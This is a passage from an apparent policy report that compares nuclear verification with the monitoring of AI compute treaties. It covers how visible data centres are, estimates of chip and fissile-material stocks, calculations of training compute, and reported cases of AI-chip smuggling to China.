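Even that conclusion is likely to weaken over time, because detection depends on how much heat a site gives off, and future sites will probably do more computing for the same heat. Koopmanschap and Barten assume about 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt. Epoch AI's projection for the fifth building at Omaha, 400,000 H100-equivalents in 79 MW, is about 5,000 per megawatt. At that ratio, a 10 MW site would hold 50,000 H100-equivalents and could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about 19 months instead of eight years. Better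 training methods may also reduce the compute a dangerous model requires.

All these figures describe sites that nobody is hiding, and deliberate concealment makes them less certain. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to conceal, but they do not rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to model covert AI projects in more detail, but says in *Additional Research for Plan A* that its members had different intuitions and still have "substantial uncertainty".

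For this reason, many specialists would rather not depend on searching for buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking the chips through their narrow supply chain. They point out that covert data centres may be hard to detect, and that individual buildings matter less as developers get better at training one model across several sites. *Introducing Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the United States and China could together locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips, assuming both governments cooperate and open the manufacturers' customer records. Even then, about 300,000 of today's 20.2 million chips would remain unlocated.

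### Silos, centrifuges and fermenters

Suppose an outsider finds a large hall full of AI chips. The hall is dual use, meaning it can serve both permitted and forbidden purposes. Almost all military technology is dual use to some degree, yet states have managed to limit some of it. To explain why states succeeded with some weapons and failed with others, Vaynman and Volpe compared 24 weapons technologies on two variables.

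Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, whether its military and civilian versions develop along different paths, where and how states deploy them, and how fast an owner can convert one into the other. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, other states need more intrusive monitoring.

Integration is how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. It determines how much an inspection would reveal. An inspector in a specialised plant learns about that plant, but inspecting a technology that much of industry depends on may expose many unrelated secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone", where arms control almost always fails.

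The first three rows of the table follow their analysis. The placement of AI clusters extends it, because their study covers complete weapons and the platforms that carry them, but not components such as microprocessors.

| Technology | Distinguishability | Integration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | High | Low | Limits from the 1970s that satellites could check |
| Enrichment plants | Low | Low | States accepted intrusive inspections |
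| Fermenters and other biotechnology | Low | High | A ban without a standing verification system |
| AI clusters | Low as to use, higher as to size | High | No agreement so far |

Enrichment plants, like fermenters, have civilian and military uses that are hard to tell apart. A centrifuge hall that makes fuel for power stations looks much like one that makes material for bombs, and a state can get most of the way to a weapon while doing nothing that looks military. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the NPT was saved because nuclear technology has few uses besides power and weapons. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but not those of other industries. Fermenters are harder to deal with because they may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*), and the factories around them may hold valuable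 processes unrelated to weapons.

AI clusters seem closer to fermenters than to centrifuges, because a change of software is enough to convert a cluster from civilian to military work. Banks, hospitals, armies and intelligence services all use the results. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that attempts to control AI "will face insurmountable challenges". They argue that military AI will probably look just like civilian AI from outside, and that states will refuse to let rivals examine the code.

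That verdict is about telling military from civilian use, which most of the proposed AI treaties don't require. A ban on training above 10²⁷ FLOP applies to a chatbot and a targeting system alike, so the monitor only has to tell a large training run from other work. This is still difficult, but size leaves physical traces, which military purpose often does not. Daley writes that frontier compute "sits uneasily between the cases" of silos and biotechnology. It needs an industrial installation that outsiders can see, but one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

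How easy it is to tell military from civilian use can also change. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, largely because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites. The United States wanted to inspect both programmes, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s Soviet missiles stood in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known launch centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Other scholars credit better satellites, but Vaynman and Volpe reply that a 1971 American intelligence estimate attributed the improvement in monitoring to visible differences between the missiles and the space rockets.

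Something similar may be possible with AI hardware if it is deliberately designed that way. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of chips (128, for example) with fast connections to one another but very slow connections to everything else. The slow links could carry text answers to customers, but not the data that a large training run needs to exchange. A hall built this way would be much easier to classify as an inference site. But someone would have to go inside to check the cables, so the design would help inspectors more than people with satellite images.

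### One cluster that does both

The owner of a site the size of Google's in Omaha could use all of it to train a model for 30 days and then to serve customers for the next 30. Epoch AI put the Omaha site at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW of IT power in September 2026. Such a switch would not be unusual. Epoch AI notes that the same data centres may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models.

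At 40 per cent efficiency, the month of training comes to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 200 times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty and 20 times the limit that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. The run would stay below the 10²⁷ FLOP at which Miotti and Aguirre would ban training, but the site would be illegal under both proposals. Its chips can together perform about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is twice Aguirre's speed limit and 20 times Miotti's. A speed limit applies to capacity, so an analyst could find that breach without knowing what the site was used for. The limits on training are harder to check because an outsider would see the same buildings, generators and cooling towers in both months, with the equipment probably running hard throughout.

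The outsider could still put an upper bound on the site's computation. Even if every chip ran at full speed for the whole month, the site would reach only about half of 10²⁷ FLOP. Unless the estimate of its chips were badly wrong, the outsider could therefore say with some confidence that the site had not broken a 10²⁷ limit that month. The bound is useless over a year, because five months of ordinary training would be enough to break the limit. For the limits at 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, the outsider could say only that the owner was able to break them, as the owner of any site this big would be.

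More detailed measurements might not show what a site is used for. Scher and Thiergart think that if a state is trying to deceive the monitor, it would be difficult to tell training from other work by measuring the chips' power consumption, though this may become feasible if inspectors also get temporary access to the code. They are discussing instruments inside a monitored data centre, which outsiders do not have. The traffic between chips is more distinctive, but Koopmanschap and Barten say it stays on the site's internal network.

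Enrichment scatters uranium particles with a distinctive composition, which inspectors can collect long afterwards. Baker recounts that the IAEA sampled three suspect sites in Iran and found man-made uranium particles at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. AI training has no obvious counterpart to these particles. A finished training run leaves records and a model, but the owner holds both. Outsiders usually learn of the run when the company releases the model. That is informative but too late to serve as a warning, a problem Daley identifies in any system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

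Daley still defends monitoring training compute, for now, because a large frontier run is "a reasonably visible industrial event". It takes chips, power and coordination, and it can produce evidence before the model is finished. The argument is strong when a record-breaking run requires a record-breaking building, because construction takes many months and satellites can follow it. It is weaker once the building exists, because the owner of a large inference site can begin a training run without new construction, and companies are building more such sites every year. Outsiders can mostly see the capacity for a large run, rather than the run itself. Daley also concedes that training compute will not always be a good proxy, since reasoning models can gain abilities by using more compute when they answer, with no new training run.

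*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives outsiders' tools a small role. It divides the problem into checking what a state declares about its large-scale computing, that known data centres are not doing unreported work, and that there are no hidden ones. For all three, it relies on security features in chips, devices attached to the hardware, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies, with satellite images and open sources as less robust supplements.

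A treaty could make those supplements more useful by changing what is forbidden. A hidden nuclear plant is incriminating because, as Baker observes, states generally have no peaceful reason to hide one. An unannounced data centre is not evidence of wrongdoing today, since companies have ordinary commercial reasons for discretion and no treaty obliges anyone to report it. A duty to register would make the failure to report a violation. Scher and colleagues' cap of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities works this way, because it applies whatever the chips compute. An outsider who found an unregistered 50 MW data centre would not need to know whether it was training a model or answering customers' questions, and inspectors could check how the registered ones were used.

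The wording of such a duty would matter, as it did at Natanz. Iran maintained that its safeguards agreement obliged it to declare the plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so building it unannounced was not a breach. An AI registry that let owners wait until the chips were due would leave the same gap during the months of construction, when satellite images are most informative.

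## Estimating stocks of fissile material and of AI compute

A register of AI chips is useful only if someone knows roughly how many chips should be on it. Nuclear analysts have the same problem with plutonium and highly enriched uranium, so they estimate each state's stock. They add up everything the state has produced or acquired, subtract what it has lost or used, and attach an error range to the result. A monitor can then subtract what the state has declared to get an idea of how much it could be hiding, although the estimate does not show where the material is.

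### Plutonium and uranium by arithmetic

David Albright, Frans Berkhout and William Walker published the first thorough public inventory of the world's plutonium and highly enriched uranium in 1993, and an enlarged edition in 1997. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts founded in 2006 and based at Princeton University, has since taken over much of this work.

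For plutonium, the estimate usually begins with a reactor's heat. For the lightly used fuel that suits weapons, analysts often put the yield at 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, slightly below the one-gram rule of thumb. Suppose a reactor gives off 25 megawatts of heat, about as much as North Korea's at Yongbyon, and runs 70 per cent of the time for five years:

25 MW × 0.70 × 1,825 days × 0.9 g per MW-day ≈ 28.7 kg

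If the state loses 5 per cent while separating the plutonium from the spent fuel, it ends up with 27.3 kg. If it then uses 5 kg in a test, it has 22.3 kg left.

The operating time is often the least certain number in this calculation. Steam over a cooling tower, or warm water running into a river, shows that the reactor was on when the satellite passed, but not its power level or whether it ran the following week. If the reactor may have run anywhere between 60 and 80 per cent of the time, the stock is between 18 and 26 kg, enough for three to five weapons at 5 kg each.

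Outsiders knew too little about Soviet reactors to make this calculation for each one, so in the 1980s Frank von Hippel, Albright and Barbara Levi used the krypton-85 in the atmosphere instead. This gas forms in reactor fuel along with plutonium and escapes when a plant dissolves the fuel. It hardly reacts with anything, so it stays in the atmosphere and decays with a half-life of just under 11 years. They took the total amount in the atmosphere, subtracted what known plants elsewhere had released, and used the remainder to estimate how much plutonium the Soviet Union had separated. The method becomes less accurate as civilian reprocessing grows, because the estimate then depends on a small difference between two large numbers.

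Estimates of uranium stocks start from enrichment capacity, measured in separative work units. It takes about 200 units to turn natural uranium into a kilogram of weapon-grade uranium, so a plant that can perform 10,000 units a year could make about 50 kg annually. The old American plants needed roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit, so their electricity consumption was a useful clue to output. But the same plants also made fuel for power stations and submarines, and electricity consumption does not show how much of the work went to each use. Analysts therefore tend to be less sure of uranium stocks than of plutonium stocks.

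### Checking the estimates against American records

In 1996 the US Department of Energy published *Plutonium: The First 50 Years*, an account of the plutonium the government had made, used and lost. A similar account of highly enriched uranium, dated 2001, came out in 2006. The table compares both with the independent inventories. The uranium figures are given as the equivalent amount of weapon-grade uranium, enriched to 93 per cent.

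| Material | Independent estimate | Official stock | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | About 110 tonnes (1993 edition) | 99.5 tonnes in 1994 | 11% too high |
| Highly enriched uranium | About 550 tonnes (1993 edition) | 667 tonnes in 1996 | 18% too low |
| Highly enriched uranium | About 645 tonnes (1997 edition) | 667 tonnes in 1996 | 3% too low |

The estimates and the official figures are for slightly different years, but the difference matters little because the United States had stopped making both materials for weapons by 1990.

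For plutonium, the official account suggests where an outsider's estimate could go wrong. The government had acquired 111.4 tonnes and removed 12.0 tonnes from the stock, including 3.4 tonnes consumed in explosions, 3.4 tonnes that went into waste, and 2.8 tonnes of "inventory differences", meaning plutonium that was in the records but that the government could not find by measuring. An outsider could make a reasonable guess at the amount used in tests but had little evidence about waste and bookkeeping errors. The estimate of 110 tonnes is close to the total acquired, though that may be partly luck.

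The error for uranium was larger and in the other direction, as one might expect when the same plants served several customers. The 1997 estimate was much better, but it was also easier to make because the Department of Energy had disclosed in 1994 that the United States had produced 994 tonnes of highly enriched uranium of all grades. Albright and his colleagues no longer had to estimate total production themselves.

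An error of 10 or 20 per cent is good for people without access to secret records, but far too large for the treaty Rotblat had in mind, in which even a few hidden bombs matter. The inventory differences alone would be enough for more than 500 bombs at 5 kg each, and the American government has no better figure. Russia has not published a comparable account. The International Panel on Fissile Materials has estimated Russia's stock of highly enriched uranium at about 680 tonnes, give or take 120. At 25 kg per weapon, that margin is almost 5,000 weapons in each direction.

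### Counting chips by the money

Analysts estimating the stock of AI chips have an advantage over those estimating stocks of fissile material, because the main chip producers are companies that sell their product and report the revenue. Epoch AI attributes over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute to Nvidia chips and much of the rest to Google and Amazon chips.

Epoch AI takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing, splits it among chip types using executives' statements to investors, and divides each share by an estimated price per chip. For example, Nvidia earned about $11 billion from its Blackwell generation in the quarter that ended in January 2025. At $33,000 to $42,000 per chip, that comes to between 260,000 and 330,000 chips. The revenue figures are reliable, but the price estimates are much less so because published figures for a single H100 range from about $20,000 to $40,000,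 and it is often unclear whether they include a share of the server's cost.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed how many chips the company had shipped outside China up to October 2025, which provides a check on Epoch AI's model. He gave 4 million for the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million for Blackwell. The model estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, about 8 per cent too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, 15 per cent too low. If each Blackwell chip counts as two and a half H100s, the model's estimate of total computing power was about 7 per cent too low.

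That looks better than the record for plutonium and uranium, but the test was not blind, because Epoch AI adjusted its price assumptions for 2024 and 2025 partly in response to Huang's Hopper figure. The Blackwell comparison is probably fairer, since Epoch AI left that discrepancy unresolved.

The other manufacturers' chips are harder to count. Google does not sell most of its chips, called TPUs, so Epoch AI uses the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them to Google, and an estimate of each chip's production cost plus Broadcom's margin. For Huawei, it combines outside analysts' estimates. Epoch AI says in *AI Chip Sales* that it is least confident in its figures for Amazon, where large known data centres set a minimum but the central estimate rests on indirect evidence. For most of the 90 per cent intervals in the database, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

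The estimates add up to 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through the end of 2025. This figure measures computing power rather than the number of chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten describe it as 20.2 million chips. It includes chips that are ready for installation, whether or not they are running. Assuming installation takes three months, Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The 20.2 million total leaves out gaming processors, which some AI developers use, and chips from smaller designers. It does not subtract retired chips.

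The figure is also almost a year old. A plutonium estimate of that age would normally still be usable, but the stock of AI compute changes quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 alone came to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the total that all manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025.

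Analysts could also estimate the total from the capacity of chip factories. Epoch AI has estimated how much of the world's advanced chip-making capacity Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Since capacity limits the number of chips, such figures could reveal an error in the revenue method, just as a uranium mine's output can contradict a state's account of its enrichment.

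### From the total to owners, users and sites

The next step is to find out who has the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese owners whom Epoch AI did not name individually, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

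Five companies own most of the traced compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned about 14.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 71 per cent of the world total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives Google around 5 million, including almost 4 million in TPUs (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million). A treaty body could learn where a large part of the stock is by questioning these five companies, if their governments made them answer.

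Epoch AI mostly estimates who owns the chips and has seldom seen a list of a company's chips. It divides most of Nvidia's and AMD's sales among their customers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Epoch AI also warns in *AI Chip Owners* that the sellers may record a sale when they deliver to a server assembler, before the final owner has the hardware. Its figures for China exclude smuggled chips, so some of the compute it assigns to other owners may be in China.

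Ownership also differs from use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Epoch AI assigns rented chips to the cloud company. To fill this gap, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading developers were using in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
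| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Of the five developers, only OpenAI had disclosed its compute over time in terms of electrical power (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025), and even its interval is wide. Google DeepMind's is wider because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and products such as search. The five medians add up to 6.1 million, well under half of the 16 million that were probably running, so a regime that licensed only these five developers would miss most of the world's AI compute.

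Locating the chips is harder than naming their owners, and the published figures for how much Epoch AI has located can confuse a reader who meets them separately:

| Date | Sites covered | Compute located (H100-equivalents) | World total used (H100-equivalents) | Share located |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 13 | 2.5 million | About 15 million | About 15% |
| March 2026 | – | 5.2 million | 20.2 million | 26% |
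| September 2026 | 86 | – | – | 44% |
| December 2026 | 99 | – | – | 46% (30–79%) |

Epoch AI gave the 15 per cent figure when it launched the database. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at the time at a little over 15 million. Koopmanschap and Barten combined the old percentage with the newer total of 20.2 million, of which the 13 sites would have been only 12 per cent. Epoch AI calculated the 26 per cent by comparing what was operating at its known sites on 31 March 2026 with all the chips sold through 2025, assuming that the chips took three months to install. The 44 per cent is from Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the 46 per cent is Epoch AI's estimate for 3 December.

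The four percentages do not contradict one another, because they describe different moments. The world total was growing throughout, so the located compute grew faster than the percentages did. Forty-six per cent of 20.2 million is already more than 9 million, and the true total must now be higher. Part of the increase came from finding more sites and part from known sites filling up. Epoch AI's figure for Abilene, for example, rose from about 250,000 H100-equivalents in March to 1.02 million now.

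The 90 per cent interval runs from 30 to 79 per cent, so Epoch AI may have located most of the world's AI compute or less than a third of it. The ratio's numerator and denominator are also not independent, because Epoch AI uses its ownership data to guess which chips are in a building, and the ownership data come from the sales estimates. These guesses can change substantially. In its June list, Epoch AI estimated that the first Google building at Omaha held 65,000 H100-equivalents, but by September its estimate was 40,000.

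Even at 79 per cent coverage, the map would miss more than 4 million H100-equivalents. Together, these could do four training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP every month, but they would be hard to combine because much of the missing compute is probably spread over many smaller sites. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first and thinks that few are larger than the ones it has found, so its coverage should be best for the sites that matter to a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. But the percentage does not measure how well Epoch AI would find a site that its owner was hiding.

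### Estimating a training run

Stocks of chips show what somebody could train. To find out whether a particular model broke a compute threshold, an analyst has to estimate the calculation that went into it, and there are two common formulas:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training data. To process one token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes roughly twice as many operations, for a total of about six per parameter per token. Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the developer achieves in practice.

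The Chinese company DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model, released in December 2024, to try both. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reported that this training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market with about the same peak speed. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and the 40 per cent utilisation assumed in earlier sections:

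2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The second estimate is 17 per cent higher, so DeepSeek's real utilisation was probably nearer 34 per cent. Both estimates put the run at more than three times the limit that Scher and colleagues propose.

An outsider's estimate could easily have been much worse. V3 has 671 billion parameters in total but activates only a small part of them for each token. Someone who knew only the total would have estimated 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 18 times too high, and would have accused DeepSeek of breaking Al Ramiah and colleagues' limit as well.

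In 2024 Meta reported that training the largest version of Llama 3.1 had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which allows a similar check. The first formula gives the same figure from the model's 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, but Meta may well have used the formula itself, so the match is weak evidence. The 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta reported are a better test. At 40 per cent utilisation they give 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, again about 17 per cent too high.

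These checks show that the formulas work when the developer supplies the inputs. The plutonium declaration was a different kind of test, because analysts had committed to a figure before the government published its own. For many of the most important models, developers have made no such disclosure. OpenAI, for example, withheld GPT-4's size and training compute from its technical report, so outsiders had no official figure to check their estimates against.

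When a developer is secretive, analysts have to rely on information about its data centre. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and described it as the largest known training run. xAI's Colossus site had reached 200,000 H100-equivalents by mid-February 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips could perform this much computation in 72 days, so the estimate is physically plausible.

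But it is much harder to show that Grok 4 stayed below 10²⁷ FLOP, the limit that Miotti and Aguirre propose. If training began in mid-February, the whole site could have completed at most about 9.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the release, just under the limit. If it began in September 2024, when the site had 100,000 H100-equivalents, the maximum rises to about 1.6 × 10²⁷. An outsider would need to know the start date, which satellite images don't show, and assume that xAI used no other site.

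The first formula also undercounts the compute used to train recent models. It counts only the tokens in the original training data, but developers now use a good deal of compute for reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and learns from the ones that score well. The chip formula includes this compute if the analyst knows which chips were used and for how long.

### A stock that wears out

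Plutonium and AI chips both come from few enough producers that outsiders can estimate a total. Fourteen reactors at two sites made over 90 per cent of the plutonium that the American government acquired, and Nvidia is similarly dominant in AI chips. Estimates of chips shipped may be better than estimates of plutonium produced, because chip companies report their revenue to shareholders, while Hanford, one of the two plutonium sites, published no comparable figures.

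The two estimates differ most in what must be subtracted from past production. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so decay since 1950 is negligible for the purposes of a treaty. Epoch AI puts the typical life of an Nvidia chip at three to six years, and newer chips may make an old one uneconomic before it fails. Ignoring retirements does little harm at present because recent sales dominate the total. If a treaty capped production, retirements would become one of the largest terms in the estimate within a few years. An owner who wanted a secret cluster could then report working chips as scrap, so inspectors would have to watch the destruction of old chips as carefully as the manufacture of new ones.

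The number of chips in a country is also a poor measure of the compute its developers can use. A state must possess plutonium to build a bomb with it, but a developer can rent chips in another country and use them over the internet. Epoch AI notes that Chinese companies can obtain cloud compute abroad in this way. Even an accurate count of the chips in China would therefore understate what Chinese developers can train, and the chips they rent abroad would be listed under a foreign cloud company.

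Finally, inspectors can use physical evidence to correct a nuclear estimate long after the event. Neutrons change the trace elements in a reactor's graphite, and by measuring samples, inspectors can work out how much plutonium the reactor made over its lifetime, often to within a few per cent. A chip that has spent a year on a forbidden training run carries no comparable record. The operator's logs may contain one, but if the operator deletes them, an analyst can estimate only the maximum amount of computation the chips could have done.

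## Tracing nuclear procurement networks and smuggled AI chips

The people who buy and ship a chip usually leave paperwork, even though the chip itself holds no lasting record of the work it has done. A procurement trace follows a controlled item from its maker, through any middlemen, to its actual user. It can explain part of the gap between a stock estimate and a list of known owners.

Analysts mostly combine customs data, company registries, shipping documents and court papers. Customs data show who sent what to whom, with the date, declared value and product code, though many countries keep this data secret. Registries list a company's directors, owners and address. Bills of lading and ship-tracking signals show the route. Court papers are rarer but often the most revealing, because prosecutors can obtain emails and bank records that outsiders cannot.

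Joining these records mostly means matching names. Suppose a small trading company in Dubai imports vacuum pumps suited to a centrifuge plant. The registry shows that its director also runs a second company, and customs data show the second company shipping to a buyer on a government blacklist. No single record is incriminating, and even together they are only a lead. Agents often register hundreds of unrelated companies at one address, and a name can change each time someone transliterates it.

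### Centrifuge parts for Libya

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch engineering firm in the early 1970s, took designs for uranium centrifuges back to Pakistan and later ran the country's enrichment programme. From the late 1980s, he and a network of suppliers sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Libya wanted about 10,000 centrifuges. The network divided the work among companies in several countries, so that each saw only its own part of the order. One of them, Scomi Precision Engineering in Malaysia, made thousands of aluminium components and shipped them to a trading company in Dubai. Scomi said it had believed the components were for the oil and gas industry. In October 2003 German and Italian authorities, acting on American and British intelligence, diverted the *BBC China*, which was sailing from Dubai to Libya. They found the components in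 crates marked with Scomi's name. The search missed a container of parts from Turkey, which went on to Libya. Libya reported the container the next year, after renouncing its weapons programme.

Governments knew about Khan long before the public did. Dutch officials suspected him in 1975, and Ruud Lubbers, a former prime minister, later said that the CIA had asked the Netherlands to let him go so it could watch him. German television reported on the stolen designs in 1979, but the sales to Libya stayed secret until the seizure. Afterwards, a Malaysian police report, IAEA inspections and several trials revealed company names and routes, and private groups such as the Institute for Science and International Security worked out how the network had operated. Their work came too late to stop Khan's network, but it helped exporters recognise similar orders in future.

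NTI's *Signals in the Noise* describes a two-year pilot project in which outsiders have a better claim to new discoveries. NTI and C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, applied machine learning to public trade data. Automated methods helped them identify twice as many potentially high-risk entities as earlier manual work had. The software could pick out 50 new leads for people to review from more than four million records. During the project, the US government added at least ten of the entities to an export control list.

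Those ten are good evidence that the method finds real suspects, since officials with access to secret information reached the same conclusion. But the officials may have reached it first, and a listing doesn't show when they did. NTI's suggestion that evading detection may one day be impossible seems too optimistic, because a smuggler who forges shipping documents also corrupts the data the software learns from.

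### Which chip shipments break American law

Whether a shipment of AI chips counts as smuggling depends on the rules in force when it left, and the American rules have changed repeatedly. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. The history below draws on those rules, Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), and guides from two law firms, Greenberg Traurig and Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

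| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to China |
| October and November 2023 | The rules cover more chips, and exporters need a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule creates a worldwide licensing system, which the Bureau never enforces |
| April 2025 | Exporters need a licence for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules |
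| July 2025 | The United States lifts the H20 restriction, and China then restricts imports |
| January 2026 | The Bureau replaces a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200 |
| November 2026 | The rules cover foreign data centres that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies, and exports to five more countries |

An H200 in Beijing is not proof of smuggling, because its exporter may have had a licence under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the licence conditions, which include testing by an American third party and checks on who could use the chips remotely. An analyst would need to know when the chip was exported and whether the exporter had a licence, but the Bureau does not normally publish licences.

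Conversely, a shipment can break the law even if it never goes to China. According to Greenberg Traurig, the Bureau reminded exporters in May 2026 that they needed a licence to supply a data centre outside China if it belonged to a company headquartered there. Selling the restricted chips within China is legal.

### Estimates with wide ranges

The most influential estimates come from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled AI chips, and plausibly a few thousand, would reach China that year. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated between 10,000 and several hundred thousand for 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Smuggling probably grew, but CNAS also had much better evidence by then, including reports of large-scale smuggling from six news outlets.

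The 2025 estimate comes from a simulation of two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, larger fronts pose as cloud companies, order directly from server makers and divert part of each order. The number of fronts and the size of their orders were based on known cases where possible, and the simulation was run many times with different values. A separate search of three Chinese online marketplaces found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. The paper calls these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers may exaggerate and several may advertise the same servers.

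Two later estimates extend the period to the end of 2025. One is by Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk and the other by Epoch AI, which compared all three:

| Estimate | Period | Chips (90% interval) | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
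| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

These figures agree fairly well, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI modelled part of its calculation on CNAS's work. Epoch AI's median estimate equals about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute at the time and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of smuggled chips from both the export and import sides. On the export side, it added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted the weaker allegations and divided by its estimate of the share of smuggling that comes to light (median 25 per cent). This gave a median of 530,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 1.1 million without the discounts.

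The 25 per cent detection rate is the weakest part of this calculation. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent possible (one of its notes gives an upper limit of 60). The total changes eightfold across that range. One reason to suspect a low rate is that the Bureau has fewer than 600 employees to enforce controls on hundreds of kinds of technology, according to *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS.

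On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the estimated number of sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, while The New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Sales per seller are much less certain, and the model uses a range of roughly 200 to 12,000 chips a year. This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The combined interval is narrower, but Epoch AI acknowledges that this is partly because it averaged the two results.

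### Supermicro, Megaspeed and Nvidia's answer

Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the diversion that Epoch AI found in public allegations: the prosecution of people connected with Supermicro, an American server manufacturer, and a journalistic investigation of Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore.

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged a Supermicro co-founder and a sales manager, among others. They alleged that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company that was sending them on to China. Epoch AI says the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, and therefore estimates that between half and all of the $2.5 billion was diverted. The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) describes an allegation that the conspirators shipped the real servers and then showed American inspectors "dummy" replicas.

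On 8 December the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) added a third defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao. He allegedly used his own companies to hide that the servers were for Megaspeed and customers in China. The co-founder is awaiting trial and the other two are fugitives, so no court has tested the allegations. But a plea agreement supports the much smaller case of Hao Global, in which 1,776 H100s are believed to have reached China.

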